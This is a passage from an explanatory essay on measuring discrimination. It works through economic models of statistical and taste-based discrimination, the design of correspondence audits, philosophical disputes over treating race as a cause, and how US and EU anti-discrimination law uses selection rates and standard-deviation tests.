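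If a firm retrains its model every year on its own recent applicants, a group's share of this year's applicants becomes its share of next year's training data. The base rate then does affect the decision rule, a year later.

### Employers who judge by group averages

Economists speak of statistical discrimination when an employer uses group membership to guess at something the application doesn't show. In a model that Edmund Phelps published in 1972, the employer sees a test score that measures skill with some error. The best guess lies between the applicant's own score and the average of their group:

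estimated skill = w × test score + (1 − w) × group average,

where w is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences in skill. Let the averages be 50 for believers and 60 for non-believers, and let w be 0.5. An applicant who scores 70 then gets an estimate of 60 as a believer and 65 as a non-believer. The formula contains the group's average but not its size, so the penalty of 5 points is the same whether believers are 1% of the applicants or half of them.

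Group size matters when the employer has to learn a group's average skill from experience. If skill has a standard deviation of 15 within each group, an employer who has seen nine believers at work knows their average with a standard error of 5 points. After 900 believers, the standard error is 0.5. Employers' estimates for a small group will therefore vary more, in both directions. Overestimates are more likely to be corrected, because an employer who thinks too highly of believers hires some and finds out, while one who thinks too little of them hires few and may never discover the mistake.

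Kenneth Arrow argued in the early 1970s that such beliefs can also create the difference they describe, and Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury turned the argument into a model in 1993. In their model, people decide whether to acquire a skill based on whether employers will reward it.

In a simplified version, the cost of acquiring the skill is spread evenly across people, from nothing to the full value of a job, in both groups. Employers give a test that skilled applicants clearly pass 30% of the time and unskilled applicants clearly fail 70% of the time. All other results are unclear. An employer hires someone with an unclear result only if the chance that they are skilled is at least two in three.

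If employers believe that 70% of a group are skilled, they think an applicant with an unclear result has an 84% chance of being skilled, so they hire everyone who doesn't clearly fail. Skilled applicants are then certain to get a job, and unskilled ones have a 30% chance. This makes the skill worth 70% of the value of a job, so 70% of the group acquire it, as the employers believed. If employers instead believe that only 30% are skilled, they think an applicant with an unclear result has a 50% chance of being skilled, and they hire only people who clearly pass. The skill is then worth 30% of the value of a job, so 30% of the group acquire it, which again matches the employers' belief.

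If employers hold the optimistic belief about non-believers and the pessimistic one about believers, they hire 79% of non-believers and 9% of believers, so Δ is −0.70, even though the groups started out identical. A correspondence audit would find no gap among applicants who clearly passed or clearly failed, and a gap of 100 percentage points among those with unclear results.

None of these numbers depends on p, because each group's dealings with employers are separate. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) notes that if the disadvantaged group in Coate and Loury's model moved to the better outcome, the other group would not be affected. Δ can change from −0.70 to 0 when beliefs change, but changing a group's size alone does not cause this.

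Group size matters when the groups share a labour market in which wages respond to the supply of skill. The skilled share of the workforce is p times the skilled share of believers plus (1 − p) times the skilled share of non-believers. If more believers acquire the skill, non-believers can earn less from it, and the drop is larger when believers are a larger share of the workforce. If believers are 1% of the workforce, non-believers would hardly notice it. In such a model, Moro and Norman (2003) show that two groups with the same abilities may end up specialising in different jobs, and that the dominant group may have to become worse off before the groups can be equal. Two markets of this kind can have different values of Δ because their base rates differ, even if their employers and workers are otherwise alike.

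### A fixed number of places

Suppose a college ranks its applicants by score and admits the top half. Scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100 in both groups, but a biased marker then takes 10 points off every believer. With a cutoff of c, the college admits (100 − c)/100 of the non-believers and (90 − c)/100 of the believers. Since it has places for half of all applicants,

p(90 − c)/100 + (1 − p)(100 − c)/100 = 0.5,

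which gives c = 50 − 10p. The admission rates are therefore

believers: 0.4 + 0.1p,

non-believers: 0.5 + 0.1p.

If believers are a tenth of the applicants, the cutoff is 49, and 41% of believers and 51% of others are accepted. If they are half, the cutoff is 45 and the rates are 45% and 55%. Everyone's chances improve as the share of believers rises, because more of their rivals lose points, but the gap stays at −0.10.

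If a single applicant became a believer and nobody else changed, the cutoff would hardly move, and that applicant's chance of admission would fall by 0.10 on average. But Δ is the effect of changing everyone at once. The college admits half the applicants whether everyone is a believer, which puts the cutoff at 40, or nobody is, which puts it at 50. So Δ is zero, and it would still be zero if the marker took off 50 points, because the number of places doesn't depend on the marker.

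The two answers differ because one applicant's religion affects other applicants' chances. The invariance proof relies on there being no such interference. With n applicants, one more believer lowers the cutoff by 10/n points, which raises each other applicant's chance by about 0.1/n. These gains add up to about 0.10, as much as the new believer lost.

*Average Direct and Indirect Causal Effects under Interference* (2021) treats such cases in general. It separates the effect of a person's treatment on that person from its combined effect on everyone else. If chance assigns each person's treatment independently, the two add up to the effect of slightly raising everyone's probability of treatment. At the college the sum is −0.10 + 0.10 = 0. (The paper calls the two parts "direct" and "indirect", but they have nothing to do with mediators.)

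An auditor wants to measure the −0.10 effect, which is how much harder the college makes admission for a believer. To do this, the auditor should change one application at a time and keep the cutoff fixed.

Changing everyone at once is more useful when the question is who gets the places. Munro (2025), in *Causal Inference under Interference through Designed Markets*, studied whether information about school quality helps children from low-income families in Chile get into good schools. An estimate that ignored competition for places put the gain at nearly 1.5 percentage points. If all families had the information, however, more of them would apply to the same schools and the cutoffs would rise. Allowing for this, Munro estimated a gain of 0.5 points. (The families themselves reported whether they had received the information, so neither figure comes from a randomised trial.)

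### When the gap moves with the cutoff

At the college, the gap stayed at −0.10 only because scores were evenly spread. Let S be an applicant's score before the marker interferes. A non-believer gets in if S is above c, and a believer only if S is above c + 10. The penalty therefore shuts out the believers whose scores lie between the two:

gap = −P(c < S ≤ c + 10).

When scores are evenly spread, every ten-point range contains a tenth of the applicants, so it doesn't matter where the cutoff is. But if scores follow a bell curve, a ten-point range near the middle contains many more applicants than one near the top. Suppose scores are normally distributed with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 15, and a more selective college admits only the top tenth.

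| Base rate | Cutoff | Believers admitted | Non-believers admitted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69.2 | 2.6% | 10.1% | −7.5 points |
| 10% | 68.6 | 2.8% | 10.8% | −8.0 points |
| 50% | 65.3 | 4.6% | 15.4% | −10.8 points |
| 80% | 61.9 | 7.2% | 21.3% | −14.1 points |

The marker takes off 10 points in every row, yet the gap in admission rates nearly doubles as the cutoff falls towards the middle of the distribution, where scores are most concentrated. Meanwhile, the ratio of the rates rises from 0.26 to 0.34, which is closer to equality. Someone who tracked the gap over the years would think the marker had become more biased, while someone who tracked the ratio would think it had become less so. The effect on the score correctly shows no change, so an auditor who can see the scores should report it alongside the gap in admissions.

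The effect of changing a single applicant's protected attribute therefore also depends on p, because p determines the cutoff that the applicant faces. *Average versus expected causal effects under interference* (2026) includes this dependence in its definition of such an effect, which averages over the conditions that the actual mix of treated and untreated people produces. Under this definition, two colleges with the same marker and the same number of places per applicant can have different effects if p differs between them.

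### Effects between applicants in a correspondence audit

An audit can itself create interference. Many auditors send each employer two applications with White names and two with Black names, as Bertrand and Mullainathan did. Among these four, each applicant with a Black name has two rivals with White names and one with a Black name, and each applicant with a White name has the reverse. If employers react to the whole set, the difference in callbacks mixes the effects of an applicant's own name and the rivals' names.

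Phillips (2017), in *Do Comparisons of Fictional Applicants Measure Discrimination When Search Externalities Are Present?*, looked for such reactions in data from seven existing experiments. He used résumé features other than names that the auditors had assigned at random and independently for each application. He could not use the names because, in a balanced set, an applicant's own name determines how many rivals have Black names.

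Phillips found that improving one application raised the response rate of the others by 31% of the benefit to the improved one. He suggests that employers judge the whole pool by the applications they see, and may advertise again if the pool looks weak. In these experiments, a strong applicant may also take few interviews away from the others, because fictitious applicants turn down their interviews and free the slots.

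If employers respond to Black names as they do to weak credentials, an applicant with a Black name also lowers rivals' chances of a callback. In a balanced set, applicants with White names have more rivals with Black names, so their callback rate falls further and the audit understates discrimination. Correcting for this raised the measured racial gap by 19% on average. The correction is based on the assumption that a feature's effect on rivals is proportional to its effect on the applicant, and Phillips found signs that this isn't always true. The evidence that applications affect one another is stronger than the evidence about how much this distorts the racial gap.

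The auditor can easily avoid the bias by sending one application to each vacancy, or by drawing each name independently of the others. Balanced sets give slightly more precise estimates, but in Phillips's simulations this advantage was small compared with the bias. An auditor who sends one application per vacancy can still use equal numbers of each kind of name across the whole experiment.

### Becker's marginal employer

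Gary Becker argued in 1957 that the harm prejudice does across a market depends on how many workers it could affect and how many employers are free of it. *Prejudice and The Economics of Discrimination* (Charles and Guryan, 2007) sets out his model and tests it. In the model, a prejudiced employer acts as if a worker from the disliked group cost d more than their wage, where d measures the strength of the prejudice. The employer hires from that group only if its wages are at least d below other workers' wages. Workers from the group therefore end up with the least prejudiced employers. The wage gap equals the d of the marginal employer, the most prejudiced employer needed to employ them all.

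If all firms are the same size and are ranked from least to most prejudiced, the marginal employer's percentile equals the group's share of the workforce. Suppose 20% of employers have no prejudice against believers, and d is spread evenly between $0 and $10 an hour among the others. If believers are 10% of the workforce, the unprejudiced firms can hire all of them and the wage gap is zero. If believers are 30%, some have to work for prejudiced employers, and the gap is $1.25. At 60% the gap is $5, even though employers' attitudes are the same in all three markets.

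In the market with 10% believers, wages are equal, but a correspondence audit could still find widespread discrimination, because four employers in five would prefer an equally qualified non-believer. Heckman (1998), in *Detecting Discrimination*, criticizes audits for surveying the average firm when the marginal firm determines the level of discrimination in the market.

The criticism is right about wages in Becker's model, but the model assumes that workers can find the unprejudiced employers without spending time or money on the search. If they can't, a believer loses time with every refusal, and the share of employers who refuse matters in its own right. Charles and Guryan mention a 1995 model by the economist Dan Black in which search costs let prejudice hold wages down. A refusal also wrongs the person refused, even if another firm hires them the next day at the same wage.

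To test Becker's predictions, Charles and Guryan combined white Americans' answers to survey questions about race from 1972 to 2004 with men's wages in about 45 states. At a given level of prejudice, Black men's relative wages were lower in states where the Black share of the workforce was higher. They were also lower where the least prejudiced tenth of white people were more prejudiced. The level of prejudice among white people in the middle or at the most prejudiced end made no detectable difference. A general link between prejudice and low pay would not predict this pattern. In the published version of the study, *Prejudice and Wages* (2008), Charles and Guryan attribute about a quarter of the racial wage gap to prejudice.

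With so few states, another difference between them could still explain the pattern. States with many Black residents are mostly in the South, where segregated schools may have left Black workers with fewer skills. The pattern held when the researchers adjusted for racial gaps in test scores, when they looked only at Southern states, and when they used each state's Black share in 1920 to predict its later share. This makes the skills explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a state's Black share in 1920 may be related to many things that affect wages today.

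Arrow objected on theoretical grounds that prejudiced employers pay more than they need to for labour, so in the long run competition should drive them out and close the gap. Charles and Guryan reply that an owner who closes his firm has to work somewhere else, perhaps alongside the people he wanted to avoid, so he may prefer to stay in business and accept a lower profit.

### When to measure again

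If more believers apply to a firm that uses the same model with the same fixed pass mark, the auditor doesn't need a new experiment. The effects at each level of the common causes still hold, and only their average may need new weights. A retrained model does need a new audit, even if its developers changed only the data. The auditor should keep a fixed set of test applications and give them to both the old model and the new one, so that any change in the effect comes from the model.

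When places are limited, a change in the applicants or in the number of places can move the cutoff, which can change the gap in selection rates. An auditor who has kept the scores can recalculate the gap at the new cutoff. The auditor needs to remeasure the attribute's effect on the score only if the scoring method has changed.

Human employers give no notice when their beliefs change. A correspondence audit is therefore worth repeating after a large change in the group's share of applicants, or after a change in the group's average qualifications or in who does the hiring. The new audit should use the same mix of résumés as the old one, so that a different result reflects a change in the employers.

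Audits of single firms cannot measure the harm across a whole market. To measure it, an auditor needs data on wages and on how long people search for work. The auditor should collect these data again when the group's share of the workforce changes or when unprejudiced employers close or stop hiring, because believers' pay may then fall even if every employer would answer the same fictitious applications exactly as before.

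## Does it make sense to intervene on race or sex?

The definition of Δ involves setting everyone's race or sex, which nobody can do. Some statisticians conclude that race and sex have no causal effects. Many researchers instead measure the effect of something an experimenter can change, such as the race an employer thinks an applicant has. Critics reply that this still misdescribes discrimination, because race partly consists of the social differences that such an experiment holds fixed.

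The dispute over what it means for race to be a cause affects what counts as evidence of discrimination. Phenomenal World's *Direct Effects* (2020) describes a 2018 National Academy of Sciences report on American policing, which noted abundant research on racial disparities but found that there was often little data on whether race influences policing "in a causal sense".

In the name swap from the section on experiments, an employer receives the same résumé from either Greg Baker or Jamal Jones. Bertrand and Mullainathan found that a Black-sounding name lowered the callback rate by 3.2 percentage points. The positions below differ on what this effect measures.

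### "No causation without manipulation"

The statistician Paul Holland made this slogan famous in 1986. As Kohler-Hausmann (2019) explains in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Holland's framework requires that the same person could have had either of the outcomes being compared. A patient can take a drug or not, but Holland regarded race as an attribute, and a person whose attribute changed would "no longer be the same unit". In his view, claims about the effects of race are really claims about associations.

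Timing is another problem. A drug trial can record patients' health before treatment and compare those who were similar, but a person's race comes before nearly everything on their résumé. To imagine a 23-year-old Black applicant as white, we also have to imagine a different childhood, and perhaps a different school and first job. Kohler-Hausmann compares this to asking how many people would have taken the Washington metro on 20 January 2017 if Hillary Clinton had become president that day. Clinton would first have had to win the election, and whatever made her win might also have changed the number of passengers.

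On Holland's view, then, Δ is undefined for race. The 3.2 points are a causal effect of the name, since an auditor can put either name on a résumé, but not of race.

### Causes that nobody can change

Pearl, Clark Glymour and Madelyn Glymour deny that a cause must be something we can manipulate. Heckman agrees, and argues that Holland confuses a practical problem with a theoretical one, because we can define an effect even if no data would let us estimate it. Loftus and colleagues treat interventions as a basic concept of the theory, much as Euclid's geometry starts from axioms. On this view, an intervention is a change to the model that need not be possible in the world.

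This reply answers the objection that nobody can change a person's race, but the problem is often that there are too many possible interventions, as Weinberger (2023) points out in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*. We could imagine changing how an applicant looks, how an employer sees them, or whether they live in a society with racial disparities, and each change would have different effects. Even imagining a genetic change before birth would answer the wrong question for someone a firm rejected last week. They are not asking whether they would have got the job after living their whole life as a person of another race, in which they might never have applied.

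The intervention do(A=1) has a definite meaning only once the analyst has said what A stands for. If A is a person's race from birth, Δ includes every effect of race on schooling and work history, and the 3.2 points are only the part of Δ that passes through the name.

Weinberger also proposes a better test than whether an intervention is feasible, which is whether race can be varied separately from a person's other characteristics. A drug trial lets us distinguish a drug that cures people from one that is merely popular with people who would have recovered anyway, because it varies only the drug. If changing someone's race meant changing everything about them, we could not tell whether race caused a rejection or was only a sign that rejection was likely.

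### Changing something other than race

In 2011, James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed treating the perceived attribute as the cause. The employer is then the experimental subject, and the treatment is their belief that the applicant is Black or white. That belief can vary while everything that happened before it formed stays fixed. The 3.2 points are the average effect of perceiving an applicant as Black, if the names reliably produce that perception and it doesn't matter whether a name, a photo or a voice produces it.

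The moment of perception also determines what an analyst may adjust for. Kohler-Hausmann describes a lawsuit over the treatment of Latino drivers in Alamance County, North Carolina, in which the government's expert analysed 20,059 traffic-stop forms. The judge objected that the analysis did not adjust for factors such as the driver's manner towards the officer. But an officer who has noticed that a driver is Latino may already be treating them differently, and the driver may react to that. Adjusting for the driver's manner could then remove part of the effect.

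Greiner and Rubin acknowledge that, under their solution, the employer isn't responsible for earlier effects of race on the applicant. Weinberger adds that perceived race can't just replace race in a causal graph, because this employer's perception can't explain why an applicant went to a worse school. Greiner and Rubin's proposal gives a clear meaning to a direct effect of race but leaves the total effect undefined.

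Maya Sen and Omar Wasow suggested in 2016 that race is a "bundle of sticks", a collection of elements, some of which an experimenter can change, such as name, dialect or neighbourhood. On this view, the 3.2 points are the effect of changing one element, the name. There is no single Δ for race, and an auditor who varied dialect over the telephone might get a very different but equally valid number. Weinberger objects that this doesn't explain why auditors choose the names they do. Changing Greg to Todd also changes the name, but the employer learns nothing new about race from it. The swap to Jamal is informative because the name is a proxy for race, and therefore not a part of it.

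In 2014, Tyler VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson agreed with Holland that no reasonable hypothetical intervention on race exists, and instead interpreted estimates of race's effect using a hypothetical intervention on people's circumstances. In their example, a regression of health on race and socioeconomic status estimates the health gap that would remain if Black people had the same distribution of family and neighbourhood circumstances as white people. Under this interpretation, the 3.2 points from the name swap are the gap that would remain if Black and white applicants sent in the same mix of résumés.

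Under this reading, whether the measure ignores the base rate depends on which mix of schooling the groups are given. In the original town from the second section, giving both groups the whole town's mix would leave a gap of −0.20, the same as Δ. But VanderWeele and Robinson give the disadvantaged group the other group's mix. The remaining gap is then the effect among non-believers, which changed from −0.14 to −0.18 when half of the believers lost their faith. An auditor who prefers this reading and wants a measure that ignores the base rate should give both groups the population's mix.

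### Is race separable from its effects?

*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) says the usual causal test asks whether someone would have been treated better if their race, and only their race, had been different. Kohler-Hausmann, a lawyer and sociologist, objects to the word "only". She holds the constructivist theory that race is a position in a social system, and that racial categories come from a history of slavery, colonisation, segregation and immigration law, not from biology. An employer who turns down Jamal Jones because he is Black is reacting to what that history has attached to being Black, whereas an employer who dislikes freckles is reacting to spots on the skin.

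Kohler-Hausmann argues that we can't change an applicant's race and leave the rest of the application as it was, because there is no race-neutral way to present a credential. Suppose a Black applicant and a white applicant both list a high-school diploma. In a city where schools in Black neighbourhoods have long been worse, an employer may take the Black applicant's diploma as a sign of a poorer education. If both résumés instead name a well-known, mostly white school, the employer might suspect that affirmative action helped the Black applicant.

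*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) makes a similar argument about causal graphs. The do-operator replaces one mechanism and leaves the others alone, which makes sense only if an attribute and its supposed effects are separate things. The paper gives the example of a graph with an arrow from "Catholic" to attending Sunday Mass. If all Catholics gave up Mass and went to a synagogue on Saturdays, the graph would still treat "Catholic" as the same category with the same other effects. For Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, Mass is part of what makes Catholicism what it is, even though an individual Catholic can skip it.

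They say the same of sex in the Berkeley admissions case. In their view, the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means in this society, so an arrow from sex to choice of department wrongly treats part of the category as its effect. If they are right, dividing Δ into direct and indirect effects has no clear meaning in this case.

The Catholic example also shows where the argument is weaker. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that one can tell an employer about a Catholic who never goes to Mass and observe how the employer responds. They object to drawing conclusions about the category in general. This objection is therefore a serious problem for Δ understood literally, as the result of changing everyone, but much less of a problem for the claim that a particular employer would have called a particular applicant if the résumé had carried another name.

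### What does an employer perceive?

Greiner and Rubin's solution seems to avoid the difficulty because it changes only a belief. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) reply in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* that perceiving someone's race also affects how we perceive everything else about them. They cite studies in which Black-sounding names led people to form beliefs about social class and criminal record, and in which people judged the same push more violent when the person pushing was Black. Other cues also affect perceived race, as people in high-status clothes were more likely to be seen as white.

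They illustrate the point with an imaginary society that believes in witches. A woman waves a small stick and moves her lips. If she has a pointed hat and a warty nose, onlookers see a witch casting a spell. If she has neither, they see a woman moving a branch and talking to herself. A researcher could describe her behaviour as identical in both scenes, but the onlookers perceive different behaviours.

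A name may signal class as well as race. If assumptions about class are part of perceiving someone as Black, a researcher who removes their influence removes part of the effect of perceived race. The researcher may have a good reason to do so, such as a belief that employers are entitled to consider class. But that reason is moral, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann complain that researchers often present it as statistical.

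Kohler-Hausmann still accepts that audits can provide evidence of discrimination. In her view, the 3.2-point difference is evidence because most people believe that Black and white applicants with these credentials deserve the same response. It doesn't measure the effect of "race alone", which she thinks doesn't exist. In her example, a man and a woman apply for jobs with the same résumé, wearing identical skirts. If employers prefer the woman, it is clear that the man would have done better had he been a woman, but whether the employers discriminated depends on what we think workplaces may expect people to wear.

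### Changing the signal

Weinberger accepts that race may be a social construct but defends the causal reading of audits. His account has three variables: a category C (such as race), a signal S that reliably indicates C (such as a name), and an outcome Y. The auditor changes S from the value it would have under one category to the value it would have under the other, without changing C.

An ordinary intervention on a name would break its connection with race, so nobody could infer race from the name. An audit works because the connection still holds outside the experiment, and the employer still relies on it. On this account, the 3.2 points are an effect of race that operates through names. The calculation is the same as for the effect of a name, but Weinberger gives a reason to attribute the effect to race.

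He compares race to the authenticity of a painting. Buyers pay far more for an original than for an almost identical forgery, and that preference is a fact about society. A researcher can't turn a forgery into an original to measure the effect on the price, but could list an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer. The experiment would reveal an effect of authenticity, even though authenticity is more than a catalogue label.

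Weinberger also uses one of Kohler-Hausmann's examples against her. Kohler-Hausmann imagines a society in which Royals wear purple capes and carry sticks, and everyone else steps off the pavement to let them pass. An anthropologist who studied only the effect of capes would miss that people are deferring to rank. Weinberger agrees, but points out that giving a cape and a stick to someone who isn't a Royal would still be a good test of whether people treat Royals differently. The test wouldn't show why they do or whether it is wrong.

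The method fails when there is no clear limit to the signals an auditor would have to change. After the first presidential debate of 2016, academics had actors of the opposite sex perform the words and gestures of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. Many in the audience reacted worse to the male "Clinton" than they had to the original, and some wondered why he smiled so much. The result doesn't rule out sexism in the real debate, since people may judge the same smile differently on a man. The director could have made the male candidate smile less, but then his other gestures might have needed changing too. With enough of these changes, the experiment would end up testing how people treat male and female politicians in general rather than how Clinton would have fared as a man.

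Even a short list of signals can leave the contrast ambiguous. Suppose a firm dismisses a man for being married to a man. If we change the employee's sex but not the spouse's, the employee keeps the job. If we change the employee's sex but keep the marriage same-sex, the employee is still dismissed. Sex fully accounts for the dismissal on the first reading and has no effect on the second. Weinberger concedes that the choice between these readings depends on social and normative questions, and that his account can't separate the influence of race from that of class.

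### How far apart are the two sides?

Weinberger argues that a complaint of racial discrimination fails if the employer would have treated a person of another race the same way. Kohler-Hausmann argues that a difference in treatment isn't enough to establish discrimination, since otherwise a dislike of freckles would count. Both can be right about the name swap. The swap shows that the employer did not reject Jamal Jones for reasons that would have applied equally to Greg Baker. A theory of what race means in that society explains why this difference in treatment matters more than one between freckled and unfreckled applicants.

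An auditor doesn't need to settle whether race itself is a cause. Tolbert argues in *Causal Agnosticism About Race* that it is reasonable to withhold judgement. An auditor who does so can still report that a specified change in the application changed the decision, and should say what in the application changed and what stayed the same.

### If a category's meaning depends on its size

Kohler-Hausmann traces the meaning of race to history and institutions, not to group size. But she asks VanderWeele and Robinson why the link between race and health would stay the same if the distribution of wealth and status changed radically. One can ask the same about a change in group size. Being a believer may mean something different in a country where almost everyone believes than in one where hardly anyone does.

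The proof that Δ ignores the base rate assumes that P(d | a, m, z), the employer's response to a given application, stays fixed. Suppose instead that employers regard believers as outsiders, and do so less as believers become more common in society. They hire 50% of non-believers, and their hiring rate for believers is

0.50 − 0.20(1 − p),

where p is now the share of believers in society as a whole. If a tenth of people are believers, changing a single applicant's religion lowers their chance by 18 points. If half are, it lowers it by 10 points. The invariance has gone, although religion and hiring have no common cause.

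Taken literally, Δ is misleading here too. Employers would hire 50% if everyone were a believer (p = 1), and also if nobody were. So Δ is zero, even though every believer in the actual society has a lower chance of being hired than a non-believer. As at the college with a fixed number of places, the auditor should change the attribute for one applicant at a time.

The claim that the effect doesn't depend on the base rate holds in most audits, because a category's meaning might depend on its share of society but not on its share of one firm's applicants. Two firms in the same city may receive very different proportions of applications from believers, but being a believer means the same at both. An auditor who sends equal numbers of each kind of name doesn't change that meaning either. The claim is less secure in comparisons between countries, or between decades in one country, because the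 category's share of society may differ and its meaning might differ as a result.

A defender of causal models could handle such comparisons by adding p to the graph as another cause of the decision, so that the same attribute has different effects in different societies. A constructivist could reply that the two societies have different categories with the same name. Both descriptions lead to the same measurements within one society. But to claim that one society treats believers worse than another does, an auditor first has to show that "believer" means much the same thing in both.

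## What can the measure prove in law?

A court can ask why an employer rejected someone without first settling what race or religion is. But Δ doesn't exactly measure either of the two forms of discrimination that US and EU law each recognise. One is treating a person worse because of a protected attribute, which is close to a direct effect. The other is using a neutral rule that disadvantages a group, and cases about it start from observed selection rates. An employer can lose such a case even if Δ is zero.

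| Legal claim | Closest quantity | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate treatment (US) | Direct effect | The employer had another reason |
| Disparate impact (US) | Observed disparity, and how much of it a given practice causes | The practice is job-related and a business necessity |
| Direct discrimination (EU) | Direct effect, sometimes including proxies | A few narrow exceptions |
| Indirect discrimination (EU) | As for disparate impact | The rule is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim |

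### Treating a person differently

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US law on employment discrimination, forbids employers to act against people because of their race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court described the usual test as changing one thing at a time and seeing whether the outcome changes. Plečko and Bareinboim therefore translate disparate treatment into a direct effect, the effect of changing the attribute while keeping the applicant's qualifications the same.

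A direct effect is an average, however, so it may not show whether a particular claimant was rejected because of a protected attribute. Suppose an experiment shows that a firm hires 30% of believers and would hire 50% of the same people if they were not believers. Of 1,000 believers, the firm rejects 700, but it would have rejected 500 of the 1,000 as non-believers. At least 200 of the 700 therefore lost the job because of their religion. The number could be as high as 500 if the firm would have rejected all 300 of the believers it hired had they been non-believers. So the chance that a given rejected believer lost the job because of religion is between 29% and 71%.

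Civil claimants normally have to show that their version is more likely than not. If this firm never favours anyone for being a believer, the chance that any one of the 700 was rejected because of discrimination is 200 in 700, or about 29%. None of them could meet the standard with the statistics alone, even though 200 of them were rejected for that reason. US law partly addresses this problem. Under *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), once the government proves that an employer discriminates as a regular practice, the employer has to show that it had lawful reasons for rejecting each applicant.

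Since 1991, a Title VII claimant can also win by showing that the attribute was a motivating factor in the decision, even if the employer would have rejected them anyway. In that case, the court can order the employer to stop considering the attribute, but it can't award damages. An employer can therefore break the law even when changing the applicant's religion would not have changed the decision.

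### Neutral rules with unequal results

The Supreme Court established disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required a high-school diploma for its better jobs. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. The Court held the requirement unlawful regardless of the company's intent, because nothing showed that the diploma measured the ability to do the work.

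A case now runs in up to three steps. The claimant first shows that a particular practice causes a gap in outcomes. The employer can then answer that the practice is job-related and necessary to the business. The claimant can still win by pointing to an alternative that would serve the employer as well and do less harm.

The causal question in the first step is about the practice. Plečko and Bareinboim reasonably cite the courts' demand for a causal connection as a reason to use causal models, but the courts have in mind an intervention on the hiring rule, not on anyone's race. The honest firm from the first section looks only at education. If it drew lots instead, the gap between believers and non-believers would disappear, so its education rule causes the gap in the legal sense. Religion still causes nobody's rejection, so Δ is zero. A court would then ask whether the job needs the education.

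An auditor's result depends on which quantity the calculation breaks down. Yu and colleagues present their method as separating lawful from unlawful disparities, but they break down the total effect, which leaves out the spurious part of the gap. Under their method, the honest firm would show no unlawful disparity. Plečko and Bareinboim come closer to the law by starting from the whole observed disparity and asking which mechanisms business necessity excuses.

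### The European versions

Three directives contain most EU discrimination law: one on race and ethnic origin, one on sex, and one on religion, disability, age and sexual orientation. They define direct discrimination as treating one person less favourably than another is, has been "or would be" treated in a comparable situation. The words "or would be" allow a hypothetical comparison, so a claimant does not have to find a real colleague who was treated better. The claimant also does not have to prove intent.

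In *Feryn* (2008), the director of a Belgian company said publicly that it would not hire immigrants as fitters. The EU's Court of Justice held that the statement was direct discrimination even without an identifiable victim. Δ has a value here even if there is no selection rate to calculate, as in the town without believers.

European law on direct discrimination can also cover proxies. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had mounted its meters at least six metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district, too high for customers to read. The Court said this would be direct discrimination if the company had done it for reasons relating to ethnic origin, even though the company sorted customers by district. The complainant, a shopkeeper, was not Roma. Changing her ethnicity would not have moved her meter, so a measure based on that change would have missed the treatment she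 complained about.

Indirect discrimination resembles disparate impact but has no four-fifths rule. A neutral rule must put a group at a "particular disadvantage", and the employer can justify it by a legitimate aim if the means are appropriate and necessary. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met a British rule that required two years in a job before an employee could claim unfair dismissal. The Court suggested that this gap did not look large enough on its face. The Court compared rates within each sex, which don't depend on how many women there are. In *Elbal Moreno* (2012), it relied on the fact that at least 80% of part-time workers in Spain were women. That figure is women's share of the people affected, and it would mean little in a workforce that was 80% female.

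### Which tests use group size?

The best-known US test comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. The agencies generally treat a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. This ratio doesn't depend on the groups' sizes, but it does depend on the overall level of selection, so it can lead to a different conclusion from Δ. For example, rates of 42% and 50% pass the test with a ratio of 0.84, while rates of 2% and 10% fail with a ratio of 0.20, although the difference is eight points in both cases.

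Courts also use tests that count standard deviations, and these do depend on the base rate. *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977) concerned grand juries in a Texas county where 79.1% of people were Mexican-American. Of 870 people summoned over eleven years, 339 were Mexican-American. If n people are drawn at random from a population with base rate p, the expected number from the group is np, and the standard deviation is √[np(1 − p)]. Here, the expected number is 688 and the standard deviation is 12, so the actual number was 29 standard deviations below the expected one. The Court remarked that a gap of more than two or three standard deviations would make a social scientist doubt that the draw was random.

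In *Hazelwood School District v. United States*, later that year, the result depended on which p was used. The district had hired 15 Black teachers among 405. If the relevant labour market included the city of St Louis, 15.4% of qualified teachers were Black, and the district had hired 47 fewer than expected, a shortfall of more than six standard deviations. Without the city, the figure was 5.7% and the shortfall was eight, under two standard deviations. The district's treatment of applicants was the same in both calculations. The Court sent the case back for a decision on the right market.

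With records of everyone who applied, the comparison is between two selection rates. For N applicants and an overall selection rate q, the number of standard deviations is

(r₀ − r₁) √[N p(1 − p) / q(1 − q)],

which is the size of the correlation times √N. The shortfall is N p(1 − p)(r₀ − r₁), or N times the size of the covariance. So a court that counts standard deviations is using one of the measures that shrink when a group is small.

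### The same Δ, two verdicts

Take the firm from the third section, which hires 30% of believers and 50% of non-believers, and give it 1,000 applicants in each town. (The Uniform Guidelines' records cover sex, race and ethnicity, so think of the believers here as an ethnic group.)

| | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Δ | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Believers hired | 150 of 500 | 30 of 100 | 3 of 10 |
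| Selection ratio | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Expected at the overall rate | 200 | 48 | 5 |
| Shortfall | 50 | 18 | 2 |
| Standard deviations | 6.5 | 3.8 | 1.3 |

The firm fails the four-fifths test in every town, but it fails the standard-deviation test only in the first two. A firm that discriminates less can produce the opposite conflict. If it hires 42% of believers and 50% of non-believers, it always passes the four-fifths test, but its gap is 2.5 standard deviations where believers are half of the applicants and 1.5 where they are a tenth.

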